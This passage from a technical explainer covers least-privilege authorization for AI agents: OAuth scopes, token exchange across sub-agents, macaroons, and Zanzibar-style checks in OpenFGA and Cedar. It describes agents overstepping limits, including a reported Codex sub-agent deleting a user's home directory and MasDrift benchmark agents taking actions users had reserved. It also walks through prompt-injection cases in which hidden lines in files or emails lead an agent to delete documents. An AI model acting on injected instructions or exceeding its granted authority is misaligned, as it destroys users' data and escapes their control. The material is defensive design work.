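| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

The `bigquery` scope limits the agent to fewer services than `cloud-platform.read-only`, which opens 27, but gives it much more power to change data. (Xu infers whether a method makes changes from its type and name, which may explain why 61 methods under the read-only scope are counted as making them.) Least privilege alone doesn't determine which scope to grant. A company worried about an agent destroying its tables would choose the read-only scope, and one worried about leaks from other services would choose `bigquery`.

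Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of permission, had no unique smallest grant, compared with 3.2% of the Google tasks built from related methods. The 33.3% figure is based on only 24 tasks. Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables. Each of these Google tasks was the complete set of methods for one kind of resource, and each Microsoft task was a group of endpoints with similar addresses. Xu did not observe the tasks in use, so the percentages do not measure how often a working agent meets the problem.

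Competing minimal grants can differ widely in how many operations they allow. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the numbers are 248 and 12,247. Microsoft assigns nearly every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the level was the same for 67.4% of competing pairs in one of the two main types of permission and 74.4% in the other. It was also the same for about 61% of pairs in which one grant really was smaller, so the scale is too coarse to help much in either case.

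A finer score would still require weighing different risks against each other. Xu measured each grant by how many operations it authorises, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches and whether it includes administrative functions. At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders for 28.7% of the competing Google pairs and for 15.7% to 23.4% of those in Microsoft's two main permission types. Vendors could remove many of these conflicts by adding intermediate scopes. For the BigQuery task, a scope limited to reading metadata would be smaller than both existing options.

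Xu also tested six frontier models on 285 Microsoft tasks. For each task, the models saw the minimal grants mixed with larger ones and had to choose the grant that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions and one that was smallest on all four measures in 66.7%. In 22.1%, another option was at least as good as the chosen grant on every measure and better on at least one.

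The 99.0% and the failure rates in FORTIS come from different tests, so they don't necessarily conflict. Xu's models were explicitly told to minimise authority and given a short list of sufficient grants, whereas a working agent must write its own request and may ask for too little or too much. When every option was minimal and the models saw only the permissions' names, they chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. This rose to 79.9% when each option also showed its operation count, which a consent screen could show people too.

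### Computing a grant from the agent's plan

MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, calculates which scopes a request needs, so that neither the developer nor the model has to guess. It sits between the agent and the services and works as follows:

1. MiniScope takes from each service's documentation the methods that every scope authorises. If all of one scope's methods also belong to another, it places the smaller scope below the larger in a hierarchy.
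2. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, taking into account what the user has already granted.
4. If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope asks the user, who can allow them once, for this session or always, or refuse.
5. The agent receives a session token. MiniScope checks each call against it and, if the call is within the granted scopes, forwards the call with the user's real credentials, which the agent never holds.

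The solver treats the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the variables are whole numbers. For each scope *s*, the variable *x*ₛ is 1 if the solver selects it and 0 if not. The cost *c*ₛ is based on the number of methods the scope authorises. The solver minimises

Σ *c*ₛ*x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one selected scope authorises each call in the plan.

Suppose Anne's summary requires `list_folder` and `read_document`, and that her document service offers these three scopes:

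| Scope | Calls it authorises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `folders:organise` | `list_folder`, `move_document` | 2 |
| `documents:edit` | `read_document`, `edit_document` | 2 |
| `library:browse` | `list_folder`, `read_document`, `search_library` | 3 |

Choosing the lowest-weight scope for each call separately gives `folders:organise` and `documents:edit`, which have a total weight of 4 and let the agent move and edit files. The solver compares whole sets of scopes and picks `library:browse`, which has a weight of 3 and allows only reading. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorized through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

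The solver's choice depends on how the developer weights the scopes. If the weight is simply the number of methods a scope authorises, the solver would choose `bigquery` in Xu's example, despite that scope's greater power to change data. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the lowest-weight set is unique, and suggests that systems of this kind show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Counting methods also ignores which data they reach. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading the events a user owns authorises more methods than the scope for reading events in general, so MiniScope ranks the owned-events scope as broader.

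To test the solver, Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications with between 32 and 247 methods each. They gave five language models the same plans and scope tables and asked for the least-privileged set of scopes. The proprietary models matched the solver's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and the open models 20% to 34%. On tasks that spanned several applications, the agent took 4.91 seconds without protection, 5.23 with MiniScope and 20.50 when a language model chose the scopes. These times exclude the wait for the user's approval.

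Zhu and colleagues estimated that burden by simulating three months of requests to a Gmail agent. MiniScope needed confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the simulated user's habits. A simulated user guided by a language model had to confirm a quarter as often as with a system that asked for approval of each method. No real users took part, so we can't tell from the test whether people would read the prompts or click through them. The researchers concede that users may approve overly broad requests.

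MiniScope treats the plan as untrusted because an injection may have shaped it. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which then requires full access to the mailbox. The access request alerts the user, and she refuses. If she had already chosen "Always allow" for full access while cleaning up her inbox, the deletion would go through without a prompt, as in case C.

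### Asking only when needed

MiniScope starts with no permissions and adds them as requests require them, an approach known as incremental authorization. MCP's step-up rule follows the same idea. With this approach, the developer doesn't have to predict every task, and the user can compare each permission request with what she has just asked the agent to do. If Anne asks for a folder summary and the agent then requests `documents:delete`, she is more likely to notice that something is wrong than if the same scope were one line on a screen she saw while connecting her account.

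Choosing scopes one step at a time could in principle give the agent more authority than choosing them once for the whole job. Xu tested this on 23,448 artificial workflows, each with two to eight methods from one Google API. Choosing the narrowest sufficient scope at each step produced a minimal grant for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of cases. The extra authority is negligible in Google's catalogue, the only one tested.

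Scopes added this way also have to expire. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as a separate requirement, since an agent can be properly authorized for every call and still hold permissions long after it stops needing them. MiniScope's session option discards new grants when the conversation ends, while "Always allow" keeps them for future sessions.

Incremental authorization requires someone to be available to answer each new scope request. Scalekit's *How to Implement Least Privilege for AI Agent Tool Calls* points out that OAuth's authorization code flow assumes a person who knows what she needs before she authorizes it, while an agent chooses its actions after consent, sometimes days later. If Anne schedules the summary for two in the morning and the agent finds that it lacks a scope, it can stop and wait for her, which is safe but leaves the job unfinished. The developer can avoid the delay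 by requesting in advance every scope the agent might need, but that brings back the broad grant that incremental authorization was meant to replace.

Choosing scopes is easier when the developer can define the job before the agent runs. Scalekit, a vendor in this market, recommends a scope-action map. This is a versioned list of the minimum scope each agent action requires, kept separate from the agent's code. With such a list, Anne can approve the reading scopes for a nightly summary that evening, and any call that needs broader access can wait until morning. If the agent plans the job as it goes, there is no such list, so someone must either grant broader scopes in advance or accept that the job will sometimes stop overnight.

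## Passing authority to other services and sub-agents

So far, Anne's agent has used its token itself, at the one service the token was issued for. Many agents delegate part of the job. A company's assistant may call a search service that then calls the document store, or the model may start sub-agents, which are other LLM agents that each handle one piece of the task. Each program in the chain needs some authority, and the document store at the end has to determine on whose authority the request is made.

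### In whose name the agent calls

An agent can call the document service with its own service account, as Anne, or as itself on Anne's behalf. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for trading one token for another, use "impersonation" for acting as the user and "delegation" for acting on her behalf under one's own name. The difference shows in the token, in the checks that the service can make, and in the log after the agent deletes document 42:

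| | Service account | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity in the token | `folder-assistant` | `anne` | `anne`, with `folder-assistant` as actor |
| What the service can check | The account's permissions and the scopes | Anne's permissions and the scopes | Anne's permissions, the scopes and any limits on the agent |
| Log entry | folder-assistant deleted 42 | anne deleted 42 | folder-assistant deleted 42 for anne |

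When the agent uses a service account, the document service cannot apply Anne's limits because the request doesn't identify her. The agent's developer has to write code to enforce them, which puts the agent in the same position as Tymshare's compiler. A service account suits jobs that belong to no particular user, such as a nightly backup.

Impersonation makes the decision depend on Anne's own permissions again, and it works with older services that support only user identities. But an investigator reading the log can't tell whether Anne or her agent deleted something. The service also can't refuse the agent a deletion that it would allow Anne to make.

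Delegation makes both possible, as long as the service reads the actor's name. The service can then compute *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *A*, where *A* represents the limits on this agent. In case C, the deletion still goes through unless *A* rules it out, but the log at least shows who did it.

An ordinary OAuth token falls somewhere between impersonation and delegation. The earlier sample token had `anne` as its subject and `folder-assistant` as its `client_id`, so a service could log both. However, the `client_id` identifies only the program that requested the token and cannot record a series of programs that pass work along.

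### One exchange, step by step

Suppose Anne's employer runs the authorization server at `login.example`. The assistant's host holds a token for her with the scopes `documents:read`, `documents:create` and `documents:delete`. To summarise the folder, the agent has to read files and save one new file. Under RFC 8693, the host can get a token that fits:

1. The host gathers two tokens. The subject token represents Anne, and the actor token represents the agent.
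2. It sends both to the authorization server, names `docs.example` as the audience, and asks for `documents:read documents:create`.
3. The server authenticates the host and validates both tokens. If Anne's token has a `may_act` claim, which names a party allowed to act for her, the server can check that it matches this agent.
4. The server applies its own policy and either refuses or issues a new token.
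5. The host sends the new token to the document service with each request.

The body of the new token might read:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "docs.example",
  "sub": "anne",
  "act": { "sub": "folder-assistant" },
  "scope": "documents:read documents:create",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367800
}
```

The `act` claim distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the host leaves out the actor token, it can get at most a token that impersonates Anne. Even if the host sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token contains `act`. Jones and colleagues also warn against skipping the authentication in step 3, because anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for others.

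A host can name several services in one request, but the authorization server treats this as a request for every scope at every service. A host that needs `read` at the document service and `delete` at the calendar should therefore make two requests, because a single one would also include permission to delete documents.

### The second hop

Now suppose the assistant starts a sub-agent, `file-reader`, to get through the longer files. The sub-agent only has to read. The host makes a second exchange, with the assistant's token as the subject token and the sub-agent's as the actor token, and passes on only the result:

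```json
{
  "iss": "login.example",
  "aud": "docs.example",
  "sub": "anne",
  "act": {
    "sub": "file-reader",
    "act": { "sub": "folder-assistant" }
  },
  "scope": "documents:read",
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791367500
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, and earlier actors sit inside it. If *S*₀, *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scopes of Anne's token, the assistant's and the sub-agent's, authority shrinks at each hop when

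*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂,

which here is {read, create, delete} ⊇ {read, create} ⊇ {read}. If the sub-agent is the one that reads the stranger's hidden line, its request to delete document 42 fails as in case A.

RFC 8693 permits a narrower scope at each exchange but doesn't require one. An authorization server might check only whether Anne may delete documents and whether `file-reader` is registered for that scope. It could then issue `documents:delete` to the sub-agent even though the assistant that started it cannot delete anything. The stranger's line could then cause a deletion through the sub-agent that it couldn't cause through the assistant. The document service couldn't detect the added scope, because the entries inside `act` identify the earlier actors without listing their scopes. The authorization server therefore has to compare the requested scopes with those in the subject token and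 refuse any that the token lacks.

The standard also tells services to base their decisions only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed for information only. A service that follows this rule won't reject a request on the grounds that an untrusted agent took part two hops earlier, so whoever issues the token has to make that judgement too.

Authority is harder to withdraw once it has been passed along a chain. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Anne revokes the assistant's token, the sub-agent's may stay valid until it expires. This is a reason to give each new token a shorter lifetime, as in the example. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA that records delegations as a graph and can revoke a single delegation. A sub-agent that serves several parents keeps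 its access as long as one independent path still authorizes it.

*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that shows what can happen when authority isn't narrowed as it passes to a sub-agent. A user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent issued a recursive delete that destroyed most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent that had access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorized.

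### A delegation that the user signs

In a token exchange, the authorization server vouches that the agent acts for Anne. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that she sign the delegation herself. Their framework extends OpenID Connect, the login protocol built on OAuth, and uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one that an OpenID provider already issues when Anne logs in.
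- An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and known limitations.
- A delegation token, which Anne signs, contains references to the other two, such as hashes, along with the limits she sets and an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. It can also summarise the agent's goal.

Anne logs in at the provider, registers the agent there and then signs the delegation. A service that trusts the provider can verify her signature, check that both tokens referenced in the delegation are valid, and read the limits. The agent can't create a broader delegation for itself as long as it has no access to her signing key.

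The agent-ID token addresses a problem that scopes do not. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only process text. It produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that the physician overlooks. With information about the agent's limitation, the portal could have requested a human review.

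South and colleagues recommend restricting resources rather than tasks, because code can check whether a directory is on a list, whereas "draft a financial report" has no clear boundary. Anne could still write in plain English that the agent may use the directories for one project but not those with financial records. A model would turn this into a formal policy for her to review, and code would enforce it. The researchers left the reliability of the translation to future work. Reliability matters because Anne would have to notice if the model failed to exclude a financial folder.

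### What the IETF has settled

Anyone may submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). A working group may adopt it, and after review the IETF's steering group can approve it for publication as an RFC. Discussion in the OAuth group doesn't make a proposal a standard, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. The distinction matters for agents because few of the drafts aimed at the group have been adopted. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, mentions a count of more than 70 individual drafts. The IETF's list of the group's documents, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, showed 16 active adopted drafts in June 2026, and none had "agent" in its title.

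Three adopted drafts nevertheless address problems that agents run into. One concerns services run by another organisation. The exchange above works because the document service trusts `login.example`, but an outside company's service probably doesn't. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster et al., 2026) combines two existing mechanisms to solve this. The host trades Anne's token at her employer's authorization server for a short-lived signed grant addressed to the outside company's authorization server. The host then presents the grant there and receives an access token under that company's rules. DeCock reports that the steering group approved the document over the summer, which puts it on track to become a Proposed Standard, the same status as RFC 8693.

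*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) adapts this for applications that share a company login. When Anne connects one work application to another today, the two communicate directly, and the connection isn't visible to the identity provider that logs her in to both. Under the draft, the first application sends the identity provider proof of Anne's login and receives a grant for the second application's authorization server, which still determines what scopes to allow. The employer can then see the connection and block it. The draft's use cases include AI agents that use external tools. However, Anne no longer approves the access at the second application, so she loses a consent screen that might have alerted her to an odd request, and the employer has to rely on its policy to block such requests.

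Inside one organisation, a request may pass through many services that trust each other too readily. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) defines a short-lived signed token that carries the user's identity and the context of the original request from service to service. If Anne's agent asks to read document 17, an internal storage service can check the token and refuse a call in the same transaction to delete document 42. The token stays within the organisation because it may contain internal details that outsiders shouldn't see.

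The documents that mention agents by name are less settled. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) would add context fields to transaction tokens so that services can make finer decisions. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications offer the `act` claim but no consistent way to represent actors across grants, access tokens and transaction tokens. Until the group agrees on one, a service may receive the name of Anne's agent in a form that it can't interpret. The status of each document in summer 2026 was as follows:

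| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Exchanging tokens, with `act` for delegation | Proposed Standard |
| Identity and Authorization Chaining | Reaching another organisation's services | Adopted draft, approved for publication |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Letting the company login approve access between applications | Adopted draft |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying a request's context between internal services | Adopted draft |
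| Transaction Tokens For Agents | Adding context fields for agents | Individual draft |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | Representing actors consistently | Individual draft |

### Narrowing a token offline

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server at every hop. An agent that starts dozens of short-lived sub-agents would have to wait for each exchange, and a server outage would stop the work. This is a serious drawback for systems that create sub-agents every second, but it matters less for long-running sub-agents, because one exchange covers every request made with the token until it expires.

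Some tokens avoid the call because their holder can narrow them. Xu and colleagues cite macaroons, a design from 2014, as a model. The issuer and the document service share a secret key *K*. The issuer gives Anne's assistant an identifier and a tag computed with HMAC, a keyed hash function:

*t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

To restrict the token, the assistant appends a condition *c*₁, such as "read only", and uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

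*t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *c*₁)

The agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, *c*₁ and *t*₁, but keeps *t*₀. The sub-agent can't compute *t*₀ from *t*₁, so it can't remove "read only". It can add another condition, such as limiting access to a single folder, and pass the result on. The document service starts from *K*, recomputes the tags in order and enforces every condition. No token in the chain can therefore allow more than the one before it, and the authorization server doesn't need to compare them.

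The authorization server receives no information about the sub-agent, so it can't block or record it. Revoking a token before it expires requires the document service to check a list, which brings back some of the saved network traffic. A service that doesn't share *K* can't verify the tags, so an agent that calls another company's service still needs an exchange. A proposal in the OAuth group on narrowing tokens for chains of agents was an individual draft in June.

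Choosing the conditions is also difficult. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that cryptography can stop a later agent from widening a permission, but the choice of scope may still depend on a model.

### How well agents pass limits on

Xu and colleagues built the MasDrift benchmark to measure whether agents still respect a user's limits when models delegate the work. It contains 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each request asks for some preparatory work and reserves certain actions for the user's approval. In one task, the agents must validate vendor payments and draft a batch, but not pay anything. The agents still have access to the tools for the reserved actions. There is no attacker, so any overstepping comes from the agents' own attempts to finish the task.

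The researchers gave the tasks to single agents, to networks of peers who hand work to each other, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work among the agents that use the tools. These are the averages over five models, without any added defence:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Eight peers | 85.7% | 0.6% |
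| One level of supervisors, two workers | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels, four workers | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels, eight workers | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Eight peers overstepped far less often than eight workers under supervisors, so the number of agents doesn't explain the rise. In a hierarchy, the workers receive a supervisor's restatement of the request, which can lose the user's limits. More than seven in ten of these losses happened at the first handoff, however deep the hierarchy was. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

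A lost limit does no harm if the worker still avoids unauthorized actions. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, often lost the limit but took unauthorized actions in only 1.0% of tasks in hierarchies. Teams of the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 9.4%. When Sol supervised Nano workers, the rate rose to 24.9%, higher than for teams of either model alone. Companies have a financial reason to build this kind of mixed team, and testing only the lead model for safety would not reveal the problem.

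The researchers then tested two defences, Source and Chain. In Source, a separate model reads the user's original request and writes a policy that the working agents can't change, and a monitor checks every call against it. In Chain, each agent passes a policy to the next and may narrow it but never widen it. Chain prevented every unauthorized action, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and lowered completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what their workers would need, so they narrowed the policies too far. Source let some unauthorized actions through, but it blocked at most 3.5% of required calls and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall.

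The comparison favours going back to the user's request over trusting each agent to pass on the right limits. This result is tentative because the main runs automatically approved every call that required a person's confirmation under Source, and the tasks were synthetic and free of prompt injection. Chain carried policies rather than signed tokens, but tokens that agents narrow offline have the same weakness if a model chooses the conditions. When a sub-agent's role is known in advance, as with `file-reader`, the developer can fix its scope instead of leaving the choice to a model.

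Training may help with roles that the model invents as it goes. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) builds training examples from skills, the written procedures for agents described earlier. From each skill, a model generated a task and a list of steps with the tools and files that each step needs. A teacher agent then used sub-agents to carry out the tasks and granted each sub-agent access according to the list. The model that generated the tasks also judged the runs and discarded the faulty ones, which left 2,871 of 4,413 as training examples. The examples did not include the list, so the trained agent had to work out the permissions from the task.

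On ClawArena-Team, a benchmark for managing sub-agents, the targeted training raised the precision of the tool permissions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B granted from 59.9% to 73.3%. Precision reflects how much of the granted access the subtask needed. The precision of file permissions rose from 35.4% to 59.5%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 45.0% to 56.6%. Training the same model on a general collection of tool-use examples slightly improved completion but lowered tool precision to 42.3%. Because file precision was still below 60% after the targeted training, the main agent's own token has to limit the access it can pass to sub-agents.

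## Checking one action on one object

A scope such as `documents:delete` covers a type of action across a whole service, however far a host narrows the token. In case B, Anne's token carries that scope, but document 42 belongs to her colleague Ben, who has shared it with her as read-only. When a request to delete document 42 arrives, the document service has to look up who owns the document before it can refuse.

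### Why the token doesn't list documents

An authorization server could in principle put the permitted documents into the token. If Anne can read 20,000 files and each has a 36-character identifier, the list alone would take up about 740 kilobytes, and the host would send it with every request. The list would also keep growing as her colleagues shared more files with her. Many web servers by default reject a header larger than about 8 kilobytes, which leaves room for fewer than 200 identifiers. A token that names only a few files for one task is practical, and Hagverdiyev's experiment used such tokens.

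The list would also go out of date. If Ben adds a file to a shared folder, Anne's current token won't include it, and if he stops sharing a file, it stays on the list until the token expires. Zuplo, a company that sells API gateways, points out that such relationships live in the application's data, so a system that relies on a token's contents either carries them all in every request or rebuilds them in its policy.

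Fine-grained authorization leaves the relationships with the application and consults them at request time, after the service has validated the token and its scope.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

Suppose the company's policy is that the owner of a document may delete it, and that anyone who can view a folder may read the documents in it. Engineers have three common ways to write such a policy:

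| Approach | Stored facts | Rule for deletion | Difficulty with this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Ben has the role `editor` | Editors may delete documents | The role covers every document, including other people's |
| Attribute-based | Document 42 has the attribute `owner = ben` | A user may delete a document if its `owner` attribute matches the user | To allow reading, the service must also collect the attributes of folders and groups |
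| Relationship-based | Ben is the owner of document 42, which is in the folder `reports` | Owners may delete documents | Someone must keep the stored relationships current |

To express the policy exactly with roles, the company would have to create a separate owner role for each document. OpenFGA's *Authorization Concepts* recommends roles for flat structures and warns that they break down with hierarchy and sharing. Attributes suit decisions that depend on details of the request, such as the user's region or the time of day. Relationships suit nested folders, nested groups, and documents that people share one at a time.

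OpenFGA is relationship-based, so its maintainers have a reason to favour that approach. The three approaches also overlap, because an `owner` attribute that identifies a user already expresses a relationship. They differ more when permission passes through several objects, as when Anne can read a file because her team can view the folder that contains it.

### Zanzibar

Google built Zanzibar to make such decisions for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of its other services. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) describe the system in *Zanzibar*. It stores permissions as relationship tuples, each of which records that a user, or a set of users, has a certain relation to an object. With names in place of Zanzibar's numeric user identifiers, three tuples might be:

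```text
doc:42#owner@ben
doc:42#viewer@group:finance#member
group:finance#member@anne
```

Ben owns document 42, every member of the finance group may view it, and Anne is a member of that group.

Owners should be able to view their own documents too. Storing a viewer tuple for every owner would waste space and make the policy hard to change, so each service that uses Zanzibar defines rewrite rules that apply to all its objects. A rule can include users from another relation on the same object, so that every owner counts as a viewer. It can also follow a tuple to another object, such as the parent folder, and include that object's viewers. Rules can combine these sets of users by union, intersection or exclusion. The median policy configuration file at Google had nearly 500 lines, and some had thousands.

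The Check operation determines whether a user *U* has relation *r* to object *o*. Without rewrite rules, Check(*U*, *o*#*r*) is true if either of these conditions holds:

- The tuple *o*#*r*@*U* exists.
- A tuple *o*#*r*@*o′*#*r′* exists, and Check(*U*, *o′*#*r′*) is true.

No tuple makes Anne a viewer of document 42 directly. The second condition leads to the finance group, and Check(anne, group:finance#member) is true, so she may view the document. Zanzibar follows the branches in parallel and cancels the rest once the result is certain. For deeply nested groups, it keeps an index of every group contained in another, at any depth. Anne belongs to a group *G* if one of the groups she has joined directly is inside *G*, and Zanzibar can use the index to check this without following each chain.

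To keep checks fast, Google copies the tuples to more than 30 locations, but a local copy can be slightly out of date. Suppose Ben removes Anne from document 42, and a colleague then adds salary figures to it. If the next check uses a copy from before the removal, Anne's agent can read the salaries. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. Zanzibar prevents it with a token called a zookie:

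1. When someone is about to save new content, the document service asks Zanzibar to authorize the change. Zanzibar uses the latest tuples and returns a zookie, which encodes a timestamp.
2. The document service stores the zookie with the new content.
3. The service sends the zookie with later checks on that content, and Zanzibar evaluates them on data at least as recent as the timestamp.

If Ben removed Anne at time *T*ᵣ, the zookie has timestamp *T*𝒸 and Zanzibar evaluates the later check at *T*ₑ, then

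*T*ᵣ < *T*𝒸 ≤ *T*ₑ.

The check must therefore take the removal into account. This relies on Google's Spanner database, which timestamps causally related updates in the right order. Anne may still be able to read the old text, which she could already see, for a while after her removal. Zanzibar is stricter about changes to content, which it always checks against the latest tuples, and a document service should treat deletions as content changes.

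In a week of measurements in December 2018, Zanzibar stored more than 2 trillion tuples, and checks peaked at about 4.2 million per second. For checks that could use data at least ten seconds old, which were about a hundred times as common as those needing fresher data, the median response time peaked at roughly 3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile at 11 and the 99.9th at 93. The paper's headline figure is a 95th percentile under 10 milliseconds over three years. Google measured these times at its servers, so they exclude the time requests take to travel from the calling service. Even so, a check like this usually takes far less time than a model takes to write a tool call.

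### Case B in OpenFGA

OpenFGA is an open-source system that implements Zanzibar's design on ordinary databases. Its model for Anne's document service could be:

```text
model
  schema 1.1

type user

type folder
  relations
    define viewer: [user]

type document
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define owner: [user]
    define editor: [user] or owner
    define viewer: [user] or editor or viewer from parent
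    define can_delete: owner
```

The square brackets show what a tuple may assign directly. The word `or` forms a union, and `viewer from parent` includes everyone who can view the parent folder. The definition of `can_delete` has no brackets, which means nobody can assign it directly, according to OpenFGA's *Configuration Language*. A user can get `can_delete` only by becoming an owner.

The service has stored four tuples:

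| User | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| `user:ben` | `owner` | `document:42` |
| `folder:reports` | `parent` | `document:42` |
| `user:anne` | `viewer` | `folder:reports` |
| `user:anne` | `owner` | `document:17` |

When the injected deletion arrives, the token passes the scope check. The document service then sends this request to OpenFGA:

```json
{
  "user": "user:anne",
  "relation": "can_delete",
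  "object": "document:42"
}
```

OpenFGA evaluates it as follows:

1. The model defines `can_delete` as `owner`, so OpenFGA looks for Anne among the owners of document 42.
2. The only owner tuple for document 42 names Ben.
3. The model lets users become owners only by direct assignment, so there is no group or folder left to search. OpenFGA returns `{"allowed": false}`.

The path from Anne through the folder `reports` to document 42 only makes her a viewer. A check for `viewer` would return true, so her agent can still read the document for its summary. A check for `can_delete` on document 17 would also return true, because she owns that document.

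The check protects a document only if the document service sends the right user and relation. The service must take the user from the validated token. If the model could supply that field, the stranger could use the hidden line to make it enter `user:ben`. The service's code for the delete operation must set the relation. If a developer mistakenly checked `viewer` there, everyone with access to the folder could delete its documents.

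### The same rule in Cedar

Cedar is a policy language that Amazon released as open source in 2023. It expresses the deletion rule as a comparison of attributes:

```cedar
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"delete",
  resource is Document
)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

The document service gives Cedar the user, the action, the document and the document's owner. Ben owns document 42, so the condition is false for Anne. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` rule matches.

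Cedar doesn't store relationships, so the service must supply every fact that a rule needs. Ownership is easy to supply because the service probably keeps it in its own database, and the service doesn't have to maintain a second copy in a tuple store. For the rule that grants read access through folders, the service would have to fetch the folder, its viewers and any groups among them before each decision.

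Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override any `permit`. The employer could use one to set a limit on agents:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete",
  resource
)
when { context has actor };
```

If the service copies the `act` claim of a delegated token into `context.actor`, this rule refuses every deletion that an agent requests for a user. It would prevent the deletion of document 42 even in case C, where Anne owns it, but it would also refuse deletions she wanted her agent to make. The rule would not apply to an agent that impersonates her, since its token has no `act` claim.

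Millstone and colleagues, whose gateway uses Cedar, note that analysis tools can find conflicting rules, rules that have no effect, and policies that deny everything. A person still has to judge whether the policy matches what the organisation intended.

### Where the check can stand

Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision should come at the moment of the tool call, since planning steps, retrieved documents and sub-agents may separate the call from the user's original request. A developer can place a control at several points around that moment, and each leaves different routes open:

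| Place | Requests covered | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools shown to the model | None, because the list only affects what the model is likely to call | A model that writes a hidden tool's name, if the host still executes the call |
| Code of the tool | Calls to that tool | An agent with another tool or a shell that reaches the same data |
| Gateway between host and service | Calls sent through the gateway | Any program with its own credential and a direct route to the service |
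| Resource server | Every request to the service | People and programs with direct access to the underlying database |

Hiding unneeded tools still gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake, even though a hidden tool's name may appear in documentation or in the stranger's file.

A check in a tool's code can use all the task information available to the host, but every other tool that touches the same documents needs the check too. If the developer protects `delete_document` and later adds `clean_up_folder`, the new tool could delete document 42 without any check.

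A gateway lets a company apply one set of rules to many tools and agents. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the data owner writes a policy that sets the maximum access, and the agent's developer can add a policy that only narrows it. The agent never receives the credential for the service behind the gateway. If it had a copy and the network allowed direct connections, it could bypass the gateway. The gateway also has to interpret each call the same way the service does. Millstone and colleagues say that calls their gateway can't fully interpret must be denied or governed separately.

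The resource server is the best place to check Anne's own rights over document 42 because it receives every request. A company can't add such a check to an outside service such as Slack or Jira. For these services, OpenFGA recommends that developers model permissions for the tools and resources the agent can reach, so that the agent has less access than the service's credential allows. Developers would have to enforce those permissions in the tool's code or a gateway.

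### Permissions for a single task

OpenFGA also lets an agent appear in a tuple in the same way as a user, so an administrator can revoke the agent's access without changing Anne's. Access granted this way tends to be broad and permanent. In an example from OpenFGA, a reporting agent that is made a member of an organisation can read all of its projects and their issues.

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes a narrower arrangement, in which the agent starts with no permissions and each task gets its own. For Anne's summary, it could work like this:

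1. When Anne makes her request, the host creates `task:summary-7` and stores a tuple that links it to her agent.
2. The host writes a tuple for each file in the folder that lets the task read that file for ten minutes.
3. At each tool call, the document service checks whether Anne may take the action and, separately, whether the task may.
4. When the summary is finished, the host deletes the task's tuples.

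In case C, the check on Anne passes because she owns document 42. The check on the task fails because the host never gave it permission to delete anything, so the service refuses the call. This works only if the host derives the permissions from Anne's request, before the model reads the stranger's file. If the model could write tuples, it could follow an instruction in the hidden line to add the missing tuple. OpenFGA describes translating a user's intent into the right permissions as an active area of research.

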